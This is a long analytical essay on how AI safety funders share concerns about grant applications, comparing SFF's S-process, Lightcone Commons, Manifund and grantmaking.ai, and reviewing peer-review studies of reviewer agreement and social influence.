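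The evaluators then discuss the applications and revise their estimates. The funder reads their reasoning and makes the same kind of estimate about the evaluators. For example, the funder might follow Alice's recommendations until her next one looks no better than Bob's first. The software combines these estimates and shows which projects would get money if the funder gave nothing, one million dollars, or two million. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts himself.

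The funder therefore decides last. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen that a funder who had planned to give $2 million could read the evaluators' reasoning and give only $200,000, or nothing. A donor who sets up a foundation has to trust its staff before seeing any of their decisions, so seeing the decisions first should appeal to an Anthropic employee who doesn't know any grantmakers.

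### Why one enthusiast is enough

Suppose six evaluators each direct $1.5 million and every project needs $150,000, so each evaluator can fund ten projects. One evaluator ranks the engineers' library second, and the other five would give it nothing. All six rank a training course eleventh. If their top tens don't overlap, the library gets full funding and the course gets none, although five of the six evaluators prefer the course.

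The course does better when evaluators have favourites in common, because they split the cost. If the same five projects are in all six evaluators' top tens, each evaluator pays $125,000 for those five instead of $750,000. After paying for five more projects of her own, she has $625,000 left, and her share of the course is only $25,000. The course then gets funded, but the library does too.

SFF partly offsets this preference for enthusiasm with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates, weighting each person equally. It would rank the course above the library. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, or about a tenth.

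The 2025 results contain both kinds of project. The evaluators worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the simulated average, which suggests broad but moderate support. The research organisation PIBBSS got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track, which had three evaluators. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 got all their money from a single track. Each track had several evaluators and two had a special theme, so these figures don't show how many projects depended on one person.

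When evaluators disagree about a project, the S-process works much like a rule requiring only one approval. That suits someone who believes, as Chen does, that the best projects often look odd at first. But it also helps harmful projects if one well-funded evaluator likes them.

### Splitting the bill

Suppose two funders have $10 million and $5 million to give in a round, roughly what Tallinn and Moskovitz offered for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The first wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, and the second wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the first pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Its total is about $83,300, more than the first funder pays, though its budget is half the size.

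Without such a rule, each funder would do better by waiting. If the second funder paid $150,000 straight away, the first wouldn't have to pay anything, and if the first went ahead and paid $100,000, the second would need to add only $50,000. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts this with investing, where people want to be early because each dollar buys more of the company.

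The rule removes the advantage of waiting but still gives funders a reason to hide their interest. If the first funder left the project off its list, the second would pay the full $150,000. The project would be no worse off, and the first funder would have $66,700 more for things that nobody else wants to fund. Evaluators can do the same by ranking a popular project low and leaving others to pay for it.

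Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, acknowledged that people can game the system somewhat, but thought it would be obvious if they did. In his experience, SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to play fair and excluding those who don't. That may be harder on a larger platform. A dozen evaluators who have argued for weeks will notice when one of them leaves out an obvious favourite, but they know much less about the tastes of a donor who joined last month.

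A round on Lightcone Commons ends only when every funder has approved its own list of grants. If one changes its budget or its order, the others can respond. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka says that if the changes keep repeating in a cycle, he will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Once the round ends, funders have two months to send the money, and the platform permanently bars any that don't.

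If three funders follow Alice, they split the cost of everything she recommends, so a project may have three backers even though only she has assessed it.

### Speculation grants

SFF announces its main recommendations about once a year, which is too slow for applicants who need money soon. It therefore gives some people budgets to make speculation grants on their own judgement before the round. In 2025, $6.15 million of the money evaluators recommended had already gone out as speculation grants.

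A speculation grant is normally an advance on what the round later recommends. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, for example, received $490,000 in speculation grants, and the round recommended a total of $1.02 million, so only about half of that was additional. Sometimes the evaluators think less of a project than the person who made the early grant. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000, but the evaluators recommended only $85,000. Seven projects received more in advance than the round later recommended, by a total of $590,000. These figures apparently leave out projects that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation, so they probably understate how often the two groups disagreed.

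These grants also affect which applications the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) evaluates. Under its 2026 rules, SFF guaranteed consideration only to applications that had received one. According to a comment under *Lightcone Commons*, an evaluator can bring in an application without one but then has to evaluate it. An applicant who gets no grant from anyone with a speculation budget therefore needs to find an evaluator willing to do the extra work.

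Lightcone Commons calls the equivalent "direct grants." If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. If she makes ten such grants and the round funds seven of the projects, she gets $70,000 back and can make seven more. Funders can also enlarge the budgets of grantors whose earlier grants turned out well, and partly repay grants to projects that narrowly missed funding.

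Repayment gives grantors a reason to choose carefully, but it mostly rewards them for predicting what the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs an excellent project that the evaluators don't understand loses the money, just as she would if the project were worthless.

It also penalizes harmful grants too little. A grantor can lose what she spent, but her score for a grant never falls below zero, so she loses no more on a harmful grant than on one that does nothing. Suppose bonuses reflect how much good a grant did, and she can choose between two projects. One is certain to do 20 units of good. The other has a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 70 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so on average it does 40 units of harm. If harm counts as zero, the second project earns her an average score of 30 and the first only 20, so she is better off choosing the second.

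The problem is worse for bonuses based on results than for simple repayment, because repayment requires the evaluators to want the project too. They may notice the danger and decline to repay the grantor, but the project already has the money by then. If a grantor gives the engineers $30,000 and they put the attacks online within a month, the evaluators can do nothing about it when the round begins.

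One remedy would be to deduct harmful grants from a grantor's score, though somebody would have to judge the harm. A funder can also stop giving budgets to a grantor whose judgement it no longer trusts. Funders on Lightcone Commons can also check grants in advance, either by reviewing them themselves or by having staff run through a short checklist, or they can let the money go out immediately.

### Lightcone Commons

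When the platform opened, Tallinn had offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders matched it. Moskovitz was listed as contributing about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $5 million between them. LTFF, which closed the following month, and the ARM Fund were each listed as contributing about $2 million, and two individuals about $300,000 together. These amounts total roughly $24 million, two-fifths of it from Tallinn.

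Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder after a call with Habryka, who wants to be sure they will treat applicants' information as sensitive. Evaluators join if Habryka selects them or a funder brings them in. He had confirmed seven for the first round, including himself. At least four of them had already made or recommended grants for SFF, LTFF or the ARM Fund. The platform gives these people access to new money, but it adds at most three new judges.

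Applicants can reach several funders with one application. They answer four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics, and can edit their answers later. Those whose applications came from LTFF, Manifund or grantmaking.ai were due to get an email explaining how to edit them. People who apply to a specialised fund through Lightcone Commons' page *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied.

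Evaluators choose who can read what they write about an applicant:

- only themselves
- particular people they name
- all funders and evaluators
- everyone on the platform except applicants, which adds direct grantors and observers

Their funding orders are visible to all funders and evaluators by default. Applicants have less control over their information. The terms in Lightcone Commons' *Apply* also make applications visible to direct grantors by default, and let anyone with access to an application publicly reveal that the person applied.

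The platform charges funders 3 per cent on top of their grants, plus 2 per cent for the evaluators whose recommendations they follow, with discounts for large givers. If funders followed evaluators' recommendations for every grant in a $20 million round, the platform would get $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000. The 3 per cent fee includes payment processing and basic checks on recipients, which a new donor would otherwise have to arrange.

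Habryka dropped several of SFF's requirements for Lightcone Commons. Applicants don't need an early grant to be considered on equal terms, and evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. He also dropped the boost that SFF's software gave in 2025 to projects with matching pledges, in which SFF promises money on condition that a project raises some elsewhere. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons have to judge for themselves how much a pledge would achieve.

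He promised recommendations by 23 October 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. Outsiders can't tell from a list of grants which projects lost support because somebody raised a concern. Evaluators may publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation was filled, so outsiders could find out which of an evaluator's favourites received no money, but they would need the written evaluations to learn why.

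### Visible concerns, free choices

If the two engineers apply for their library through Lightcone Commons, the evaluator who consults the security researcher can write that the library may help criminals, and every funder can read this before paying. Another evaluator can add the former employer's story. The fifth funder in the opening example had no such information. Evaluators in later rounds will also be able to see past comments that their writers shared widely, so a donor who joins in 2027 may find a warning from 2026 without knowing whom to ask.

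But a funder who reads the warning can still make the grant. Habryka gives funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants, because he wants people with very different views to share the platform, criticise one another's plans and split the cost of grants they agree on. He keeps the right to refuse to process a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay from its own account.

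The platform also shows each application to more people. The launch post named eight funders and seven evaluators. If all fifteen judged the library independently, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of at least one approval would be 79 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the original five. The warning would have to cut each person's chance of approving from 10 per cent to about 3.5 per cent to bring the overall chance back to 41 per cent.

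A clear warning from a specialist could easily do that, but a vague one probably couldn't. The real risk is also lower than 79 per cent, because some people will never open the application and an evaluator can direct money only if a funder follows her. Even so, the platform makes harmful grants less likely only when somebody spots the danger and explains it convincingly; otherwise, the extra readers increase the risk.

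Evaluators have little financial reason to look for dangers in other people's favourite projects. An evaluator earns 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through her. She earns nothing directly for spending ten hours finding out that someone else's favourite is dangerous, though funders can read her comments and may trust her with more money next time. She has no strong incentive to hide doubts about her own choices, because if funders dropped one, the money would usually go to the next project on her list and she would still be paid.

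An evaluator who has heard a complaint about how an applicant treats staff will probably use the visibility settings to show it only to a few people she trusts. Habryka expects evaluators to restrict more of what they write as the number of funders grows. The newest donors, who have the fewest contacts, would then be the least likely to see the most serious concerns about character. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking funders, in a short comment that everyone can read, to contact her before they pay.

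### When the organisers intervene

The people who run a round can restrict it even if no participant has a veto. In his interview with Chen, Habryka said that SFF's organisers stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations in 2026. He said about 25 organisations had been told they would get money and then learned that it wouldn't come through speculation grants. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled $5 million or $6 million, but said the total could be anywhere from $3 million to $10 million. One was for $500,000.

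Habryka said these groups were relying on the money, so the restriction would have hurt them more than a simple refusal. If SFF also kept its usual entry rule, they would have needed an evaluator to bring them into the main round. But Habryka was describing grants that SFF had delayed, so some of the groups may have received money later.

He also objected to an SFF policy that, as he described it, permanently bans anyone who does something that remotely looks like advocating violence, or who tells a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. He thought such rules discouraged people from speaking freely and invited political attacks on applicants. He considered SFF too risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants it allows, and said the block on speculation grants finally pushed him to build an alternative.

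Habryka knows SFF well, but he was describing a dispute with an organisation he was about to compete with, and his figures were guesses. SFF's organisers may have had legal or political worries that he left out. If they feared that a clumsy campaign would damage the whole field, that is a risk a group might reasonably act on together. But a block on all advocacy organisations also stops careful campaigns, and it overrides the speculation grantors, whom SFF chose for their judgement of individual projects.

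The two platforms therefore fail in different ways. At SFF, a few organisers can stop a whole category of grants, including good ones, while a funder on Lightcone Commons can ignore every warning and still make a grant. An organisation that SFF turns away can apply to Lightcone Commons, which reduces the harm from SFF's mistaken restrictions but also weakens the correct ones. Tallinn is the main funder of both, so his choices about whom to follow may matter more than either platform's rules.

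### Two hundred applications

The S-process depends on evaluators having time to read. In the 2026 SFF round, they had more than 200 applications to review, even after the filter removed those without an initial endorsement. SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if they spent none of that time in meetings. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could keep track of so many applications at once and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He already knew many of the applicants and regularly put in more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, but still felt short of time.

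Part of the strain came from SFF's procedures. Mowshowitz complained that evaluators had to deal with every application several times, often unproductively, and do much of the work in small pieces. Habryka told Chen that it was "insane" to want every evaluator to read every application, but commenters under *Lightcone Commons* pointed out that SFF asks evaluators to skim all the applications, not to evaluate them all in depth. Habryka said in the same discussion that at least one person investigates each application.

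The shortage of time is harder to justify given how much money each evaluator directs. In 2025, twelve evaluators recommended a total of $34.33 million, an average of nearly $3 million each. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for six evaluators to recommend $10 million to $20 million in the main track alone, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Mowshowitz noted that an evaluator might direct as much money in a round as she earns in her life. He thought better software and AI tools had helped and could save much more time.

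Lightcone Commons expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, and then 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. Its staff first read every application, rate it from one to five stars and label its subject. Evaluators can then ignore anything outside their field, as Mowshowitz planned to do. One commenter asked whether the staff ratings would steer money towards projects the staff liked. They could, because a busy evaluator is likely to start with the applications that have the most stars.

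Funders can spend much less time. Habryka suggests two or three hours for a funder who brings an evaluator they already trust, about ten hours for one who needs to choose among evaluators, and 50 hours for one who wants to pick projects directly. A busy donor will probably choose one of the first two, and so will depend on how carefully the evaluators have read.

Mowshowitz had also planned a new edition of his annual guide to nonprofits, which any donor can read. In December, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hadn't had time for it and offered a shorter update instead. He didn't blame his work as an evaluator, but many funders want help from the few people trusted to do this kind of work.

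Letting evaluators specialise saves time, but it also changes who is likely to notice a danger. Suppose an evaluator who skims an application has a 10 per cent chance of spotting that the project could do harm, and one who reads it closely has a 50 per cent chance. If twelve people skim it, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one will spot the danger. If two people read it closely, the chance is 75 per cent. Specialising therefore doesn't make a danger more likely to be missed, provided at least two evaluators read each risky project closely. If only one does, the chance of spotting it falls to 50 per cent, and that evaluator may well be the one who is keen to fund the project. Before following a recommendation for an application like the engineers' library, a funder should ask whether anyone else on the platform has read it closely.

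## Publishing applications and reviews

A donor who wants to know what other funders think of the engineers' library can phone the ones she knows, or join Lightcone Commons if Habryka approves her. Some people in the field would rather publish applications and reviews online, where she could read them without knowing anybody.

### Manifund's public proposals

Applicants post proposals and budgets on Manifund's website, where anyone can read them, comment or donate. Much of the money comes from regrantors, who can decide to make a grant without anyone else's agreement. The regrantor posts the amount, usually with reasons, and Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits Manifund's charitable purposes before they pay it.

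By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. They often back the same projects. Of the 20 projects that received the most money in the year or so from April 2025, 12 had funding from more than one regrantor.

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI, received the most money, with $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. Neel Nanda had asked it to apply and seems to have given first, with $200,000. Ethan Perez added $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had strongly influenced his own safety research. Another donor can therefore see that Perez had his own reasons for giving, without having to ask him.

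The published reasons also show where regrantors relied on other people. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Thomas Larsen backed a more unusual research project after people he trusted gave "universally positive" references. He did not say who they were or what else they told him, so on this point readers know little more than readers of LTFF's 2019 report did.

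Publicity sometimes brings in a funder who would otherwise have missed a project. Open Philanthropy planned to recommend $5,000 for an overview of AI safety research in 2024 after an employee read about it in a post by Chen. But outsiders can't tell why a proposal has attracted no money. No regrantor has to read any particular proposal, so all 22 may have rejected it or none may have opened it. Outsiders can't find out from Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, because funders seldom publish their rejections.

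### The first round on grantmaking.ai

The site grantmaking.ai, which opened its first grant round in June 2026, is meant to fill some of these gaps. Its developers use public sources to create a profile for each organisation or researcher, who can then take it over and add how long their money will last, how much they want to raise and where else they have applied. Donors could look up this information instead of having to ask for it, provided applicants keep their profiles current and disclose rejections.

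Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, supplied the money and Manifund paid it out. Applications were mostly public, and so were the names of the three reviewers:

- Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research firm Arb
- Ryan Kidd, head of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers
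- Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has given away more than $1.5 million

Under the terms that Manifund published, grantees had to report any other funding they received during the round and post public updates every quarter.

Because the reviewers are named, outsiders can check, for example, whether Kidd's recommendations favour people who trained at MATS. But all three reviewers were already Manifund regrantors, so the round made the process more public without adding new judges. Newcomers could win a share of the $100,000 that the organisers set aside as grantmaking budgets for the best commenters.

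By early August the round had paid 18 grants worth $557,800 and offered $239,650 to eight more projects, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. The 26 grants averaged about $30,700, with none below $10,000 and seven at the $50,000 limit. The grants included $50,000 for work on taxing AI use to reduce concentration of power, $27,000 for the AI safety community in Argentina and $20,000 for freedom-of-information requests about AI risks. The first payments went out within about three weeks of the launch, much faster than in an SFF round.

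A project apparently needed only one enthusiastic reviewer to be funded. Leech is the only recommender named in the payment notes for six of the projects, and Kidd and Abramovitch are named jointly for one, though other reviewers may have agreed without being mentioned.

It is harder to find out about the projects that lost. Neither Brooks's announcement nor the payment record includes the number of applicants, so nobody can work out an acceptance rate from them. The payment record covers only projects that won, so it contains only favourable recommendations. The site also has private comments from reviewers and other funders, where reviewers could put their doubts. Brooks invited donors to get in touch if they wanted access to these comments. The site's developers complained that grantmakers' opinions stay in private conversations, but a donor who doesn't ask for access may see only the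 praise.

### What people won't write in public

An applicant who abandoned her last project because of a family tragedy can explain this to one funder in confidence, but anyone could read the explanation on a public form. When Manifund's programme began in 2023, someone pointed out that publishing such details exposes people with rare names more, because their applications are easier to find by searching for their names than those of someone called John Smith.

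Many applicants care about privacy. In 2022 and early 2023, LTFF received about one privacy request for every six grants it paid. The new site lets applicants keep some sensitive details private. Manifund originally suggested that people with sensitive requests apply to LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. That advice is reasonable as long as other funders keep accepting private applications, but LTFF has since closed.

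Even Manifund has found full openness difficult. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, disclosed that "Carol", who had been helping Manifund's users for two months, was Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. She had started on a trial and didn't want a public announcement when she might have to leave a month later. Applicants who fear a public rejection have a similar worry. Chen still endorsed the pseudonym but acknowledged that Manifund had compromised on transparency. Some readers objected strongly to the appointment once they learned of it.

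Reviewers have their own reasons not to publish their reviews. They may need the applicant's goodwill later, and a false accusation in public carries more legal risk than an honest answer to a colleague. Some evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund prefer to stay anonymous. A detailed public warning about the engineers' library might also reveal the attacks that make it dangerous.

When funders leave criticism unpublished, a donor learns little from seeing none on a proposal's page. In the earlier batch of 100 proposals, 10 were harmful, and the funder privately flagged 6 of those and 1.8 of the others. A colleague who asked about a proposal and heard of no flag could lower his estimate of the chance of harm from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the funder published only one in six of its warnings, a published warning would still mean a 77 per cent chance of harm, the same as a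 private one. But a proposal without a published warning would have a 9 per cent chance, barely below the original 10 per cent.

### Copying in the open

Reviewers can also influence one another when reviews are public. Ethan Cole, commenting on Brooks's announcement, warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by famous names. He suggested collecting each person's view privately before they read the discussion and comparing it with their view afterwards. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' private scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

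Cole's method would show the organisers when discussion helps. Suppose three reviewers score a project 4, 1 and 1, and all give it 4 after talking. If the first reviewer pointed out an experiment the others had missed, the discussion improved the decision. If the others raised their scores because she is well known, the organisers should count the three scores as one opinion. Without the earlier scores, the organisers would not know that the reviewers had first disagreed.

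Manifund's records are unclear in the same way. In March 2026, four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a project on the oversight of AI. They may have agreed to give equal amounts, or each may have judged the project separately.

Doubts can spread too. Mckiev, who answered applicants' questions under the announcement, thought there was more money available at the time than great applications. A donor who believes this will probably assume a proposal with no donations is bad, even if nobody has read it. If it is still unfunded a month later, the next donor will draw the same conclusion with more confidence.

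Chen has shown how damaging an early public verdict could be. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, he looked back at his first impressions of three projects that turned out to account for almost all the value of an earlier funding round. He had thought one very promising and another too geeky, and the third, the Base Rate Times, had "looked like a scam". He was happy to have been wrong about the last two. If he had posted his opinions of them before anyone invested, they might have struggled to find backers. Publishing his impressions afterwards did little harm and gave readers some idea of how far to trust them, which readers rarely get from funders who keep theirs private.

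### Applicants who want criticism

Dawn Drescher, whose platform AI Safety Impact Markets also relied on public proposals, thought that fears about applicants' reputations were exaggerated. Most of the people Drescher had talked to were eager for feedback, which funders rarely gave them. If an applicant improves the plan, the criticism counts only against the old draft. A public explanation can even help an applicant if the funder writes that it declined only because it couldn't find an expert to assess the work, since other funders can then stop suspecting something worse. Applicants also save time by posting one proposal instead of filling in a different form for every funder.

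This is plausible for criticism of a plan, though people who talk to the founder of a public platform are probably less worried about publicity than most. Drescher's example about character is less convincing. If a rumour calls an applicant a drug addict, her flatmate could make a symbolic donation and explain that the applicant only takes tiny doses of LSD. But that explanation would also reveal her drug use to any future employer who searches for her name.

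Drescher was more concerned about plagiarism, dishonesty and mistreatment of colleagues, and considered a section where people could report them anonymously, which would protect those who fear retaliation. But readers couldn't tell whether three reports came from three different people, and the applicant might not know enough about the accusation to answer it.

In November 2026 Young wanted AI safety to have some way to report problems, though he didn't know how to prevent it from having a chilling effect. Chen answered that there should be an "AI safety court" to judge allegations on behalf of events, shared spaces and admissions processes. A court could hear frightened witnesses in private and give funders a finding instead of a rumour. But if funders all relied on it, one wrong finding could shut someone out everywhere, so the accused would need a real chance to reply and appeal.

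For everyday opinions about applicants, Chen preferred the open channel he had suggested under Linch's post. Anyone could read it, but only grantmakers could write in it, to keep out noise. New donors could follow the conversation without an invitation, and applicants could find out why funders hesitate. Applicants couldn't reply under this rule, but the channel could make an exception and allow them one answer to each criticism. The harder problem is that 3 per cent of the time, Chen would not want to share Manifund's views. In his hypothetical lists, only three or four projects in 100 did serious damage. If the comments he would keep private are mostly about projects like those, the channel would leave out the warnings that other funders need most.

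### Who sees a concern and who can answer it

| | Private enquiry | Members' platform | Full publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A call between two funders | Lightcone Commons | Public comments on Manifund |
| Who sees a concern | The funder that asked | Funders and evaluators, unless the writer restricts it | Anyone, including the applicant |
| Who can answer it | The funder that asked; the applicant only if someone tells her | Other members; the applicant only if someone tells her | Anyone, including the applicant |
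| What people tend to leave unwritten | Most of it, if they talk by phone; nobody hears about a concern unless they ask | Complaints made in confidence, and doubts the writer would share with only a few members | Most doubts about character, private circumstances and dangerous technical details |

The best place to share a concern depends on what it is. If a funder thinks $150,000 is too much for the engineers' library, it loses little by saying so publicly, and the engineers can correct its figures. The security researcher's warning is better suited to a members' platform, where every funder can read it before paying but criminals can't. The former employer's story should probably stay in a private conversation until someone has heard the lead engineer's side.

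A donor can also use public sites to find people to ask about a project. Grantmaking.ai may show that Leech recommended it, and Manifund shows which regrantors funded it. Before giving a large sum, she can ask one of them what they didn't publish.

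## Evidence on whether shared verdicts improve decisions

No published study seems to have tested whether AI safety funders decide better after consulting one another. Such a study would need records of each funder's opinion before and after consulting, which funders don't publish. The closest evidence comes from studies of scientists who review research grant applications, mostly in medicine. These studies measure how often reviewers agree and what they do when they learn others' opinions.

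In the experiments, reviewers judged the scientific merit of a written application without knowing who had applied, and nobody asked them whether the project could do serious harm. A funder who phones a colleague often wants information that isn't in the application, such as a former employer's account of the lead engineer. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when funders share verdicts, but we can learn little from them about the value of sharing facts.

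### How often reviewers agree

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 of the 134,991 reviews they had collected from four Norwegian research funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders used three to five reviews per application, but they would have needed to average 8 to 14 independent reviews to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

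If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). At the Research Council of Norway, which supplied most of the data, r was 0.23. Averaging two reviews would raise reliability to 0.37, and averaging five would raise it to 0.60, but it would stay at 0.23 if four of the five reviewers copied the first.

Funders sometimes discount a colleague's opinion because he is known to be harsh, but correcting every Norwegian score for the reviewer's general strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement arose from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Outside experts disagreed more than other reviewers, by about 15 per cent of the average disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may see more to argue about, or may receive the most complex applications. Two security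 researchers could likewise disagree about the engineers' library without either being careless.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, for which 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better, and the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. But all 25 had won funding, some only after revision, so they were probably close in quality. UW–Madison explained when it announced the findings that the scores could not separate the proposals left after the weaker ones were gone. AI safety funders have the same difficulty when they argue about borderline projects, but they should find it easier to agree about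 a plainly bad one.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time on the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap. If two reviewers each rejected 80 per cent of applications at random, they would agree on 80 per cent of the applications the first rejected but only 20 per cent of those the first accepted. Two funders who both refuse most applicants will therefore often refuse the same person, even if neither has learned much about her.

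Reviewers can agree closely without being able to tell good projects from bad ones. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found close agreement among reviewers of a European Union research programme, and thought this might partly be because the proposals were so strong. If every proposal gets a high score, the reviewers agree but a funder can't tell which proposal is best. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest disagreements but the least reliable reviews, because its scores varied so little.

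### What discussion does

If five funders discuss a project and all end up against it, they may have pooled what they knew, or four may have deferred to the fifth. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels to assess a shared pool of 25 NIH applications. Three panel members scored each application in advance. Each panel then discussed the better-rated half of its applications for about 15 minutes each and scored them again.

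The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it, while average agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. If discussion had mainly brought out the real strengths and weaknesses of the applications, agreement between panels should have risen too.

On the NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. One application went to all four panels. The first gave it a 2 and the third a 5, while the fourth ranked it too low to discuss. In another case, three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very favorable score. All three changed their scores to 5, although the chair had added no new facts. Another panel, whose reviewers had started from the same average score, gave that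 application a 3.

The evidence that discussion drives panels apart is not strong. It rests on 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and the increase in the gap between panels fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Still, there was no sign that discussion brought the panels together. When funders reach the same verdict after a call, their agreement does not prove that the verdict is right.

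### Seeing other people's scores

Discussion mixes arguments with social pressure, so in two further experiments reviewers saw only scores. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes the first. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and set them all either above or below the reviewer's own. A control group saw only their own scores again.

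Reviewers who saw other scores changed their own 47 per cent of the time, usually by one point and almost always towards the scores they saw. Nobody in the control group changed a score. Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64 per cent of the time, but those who had given very low scores raised them only 24 per cent of the time.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second, in which 92 reviewers assessed 50 proposals about microbes in the human body, competing for awards of up to $50,000 each. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with theirs. Those who saw higher scores raised their own by only 0.45 points. If a funder reacted this way and heard equally many lower and higher opinions, its scores would fall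 by about 0.15 points per project on average.

This difference is less certain than it looks. A reviewer who gives the highest score can only see lower ones, and the reverse is true for the lowest score. Chance therefore didn't decide which kind of score these reviewers saw, and generous and harsh reviewers may differ in how readily they change their minds. Reviewers who gave middling scores could have seen either kind, so they provide a fairer test. They moved by nearly the same amount in both directions, down 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and up 0.56 after seeing higher ones. In the first experiment alone, they changed their scores about half the time in either case. Seeing a lower score probably does move people more than seeing a higher one, but mainly when they started out very enthusiastic.

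That exception matters for funders who hope to find great projects that look odd. Such a project may depend on one person who gives it top marks, who is also the most likely to back down after hearing that others were unimpressed. In the second experiment, reviewers also had to explain their final scores. After seeing lower scores, they tended to go back to the proposal and look for weaknesses they had missed. A funder worried about a library of working attacks would want a colleague to do this, but it would be less helpful for a stipend that could at worst waste money.

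To estimate how this might affect real awards, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match scores other reviewers had actually given. Reviewers lowered 40 of their scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Ranking those proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of ten winners in the first competition and two of five in the second. Nobody followed the projects to find out whether the new winners were better. Sending the same proposals to different reviewers would also have changed some winners, so the turnover alone doesn't show that sharing scores made the decisions worse.

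Some reviewers also changed their scores more often than others. In the first experiment, women did so about 13 percentage points more often than men, particularly in fields with few women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers did so about 24 points less often than others with similar characteristics. Their confidence doesn't seem to have come from greater accuracy, because Teplitskiy and colleagues found almost no link between how often a reviewer was cited and how close her first score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores.

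The reviewers in both experiments were anonymous and saw only numbers. AI safety funders usually know whose opinion they are hearing and may want that person's goodwill or money later, so they could easily feel more pressure to give way. But a funder who explains her verdict also gives her colleague reasoning to check, and neither experiment tested the effect of such explanations.

### What became of early LTFF grants

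Better decisions should eventually produce better projects. But AI safety funders have published little about how their grants turned out.

The most systematic outside check covers grants that LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public information about 23 of these grants about two years later and judged each against what the fund had hoped for. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

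| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

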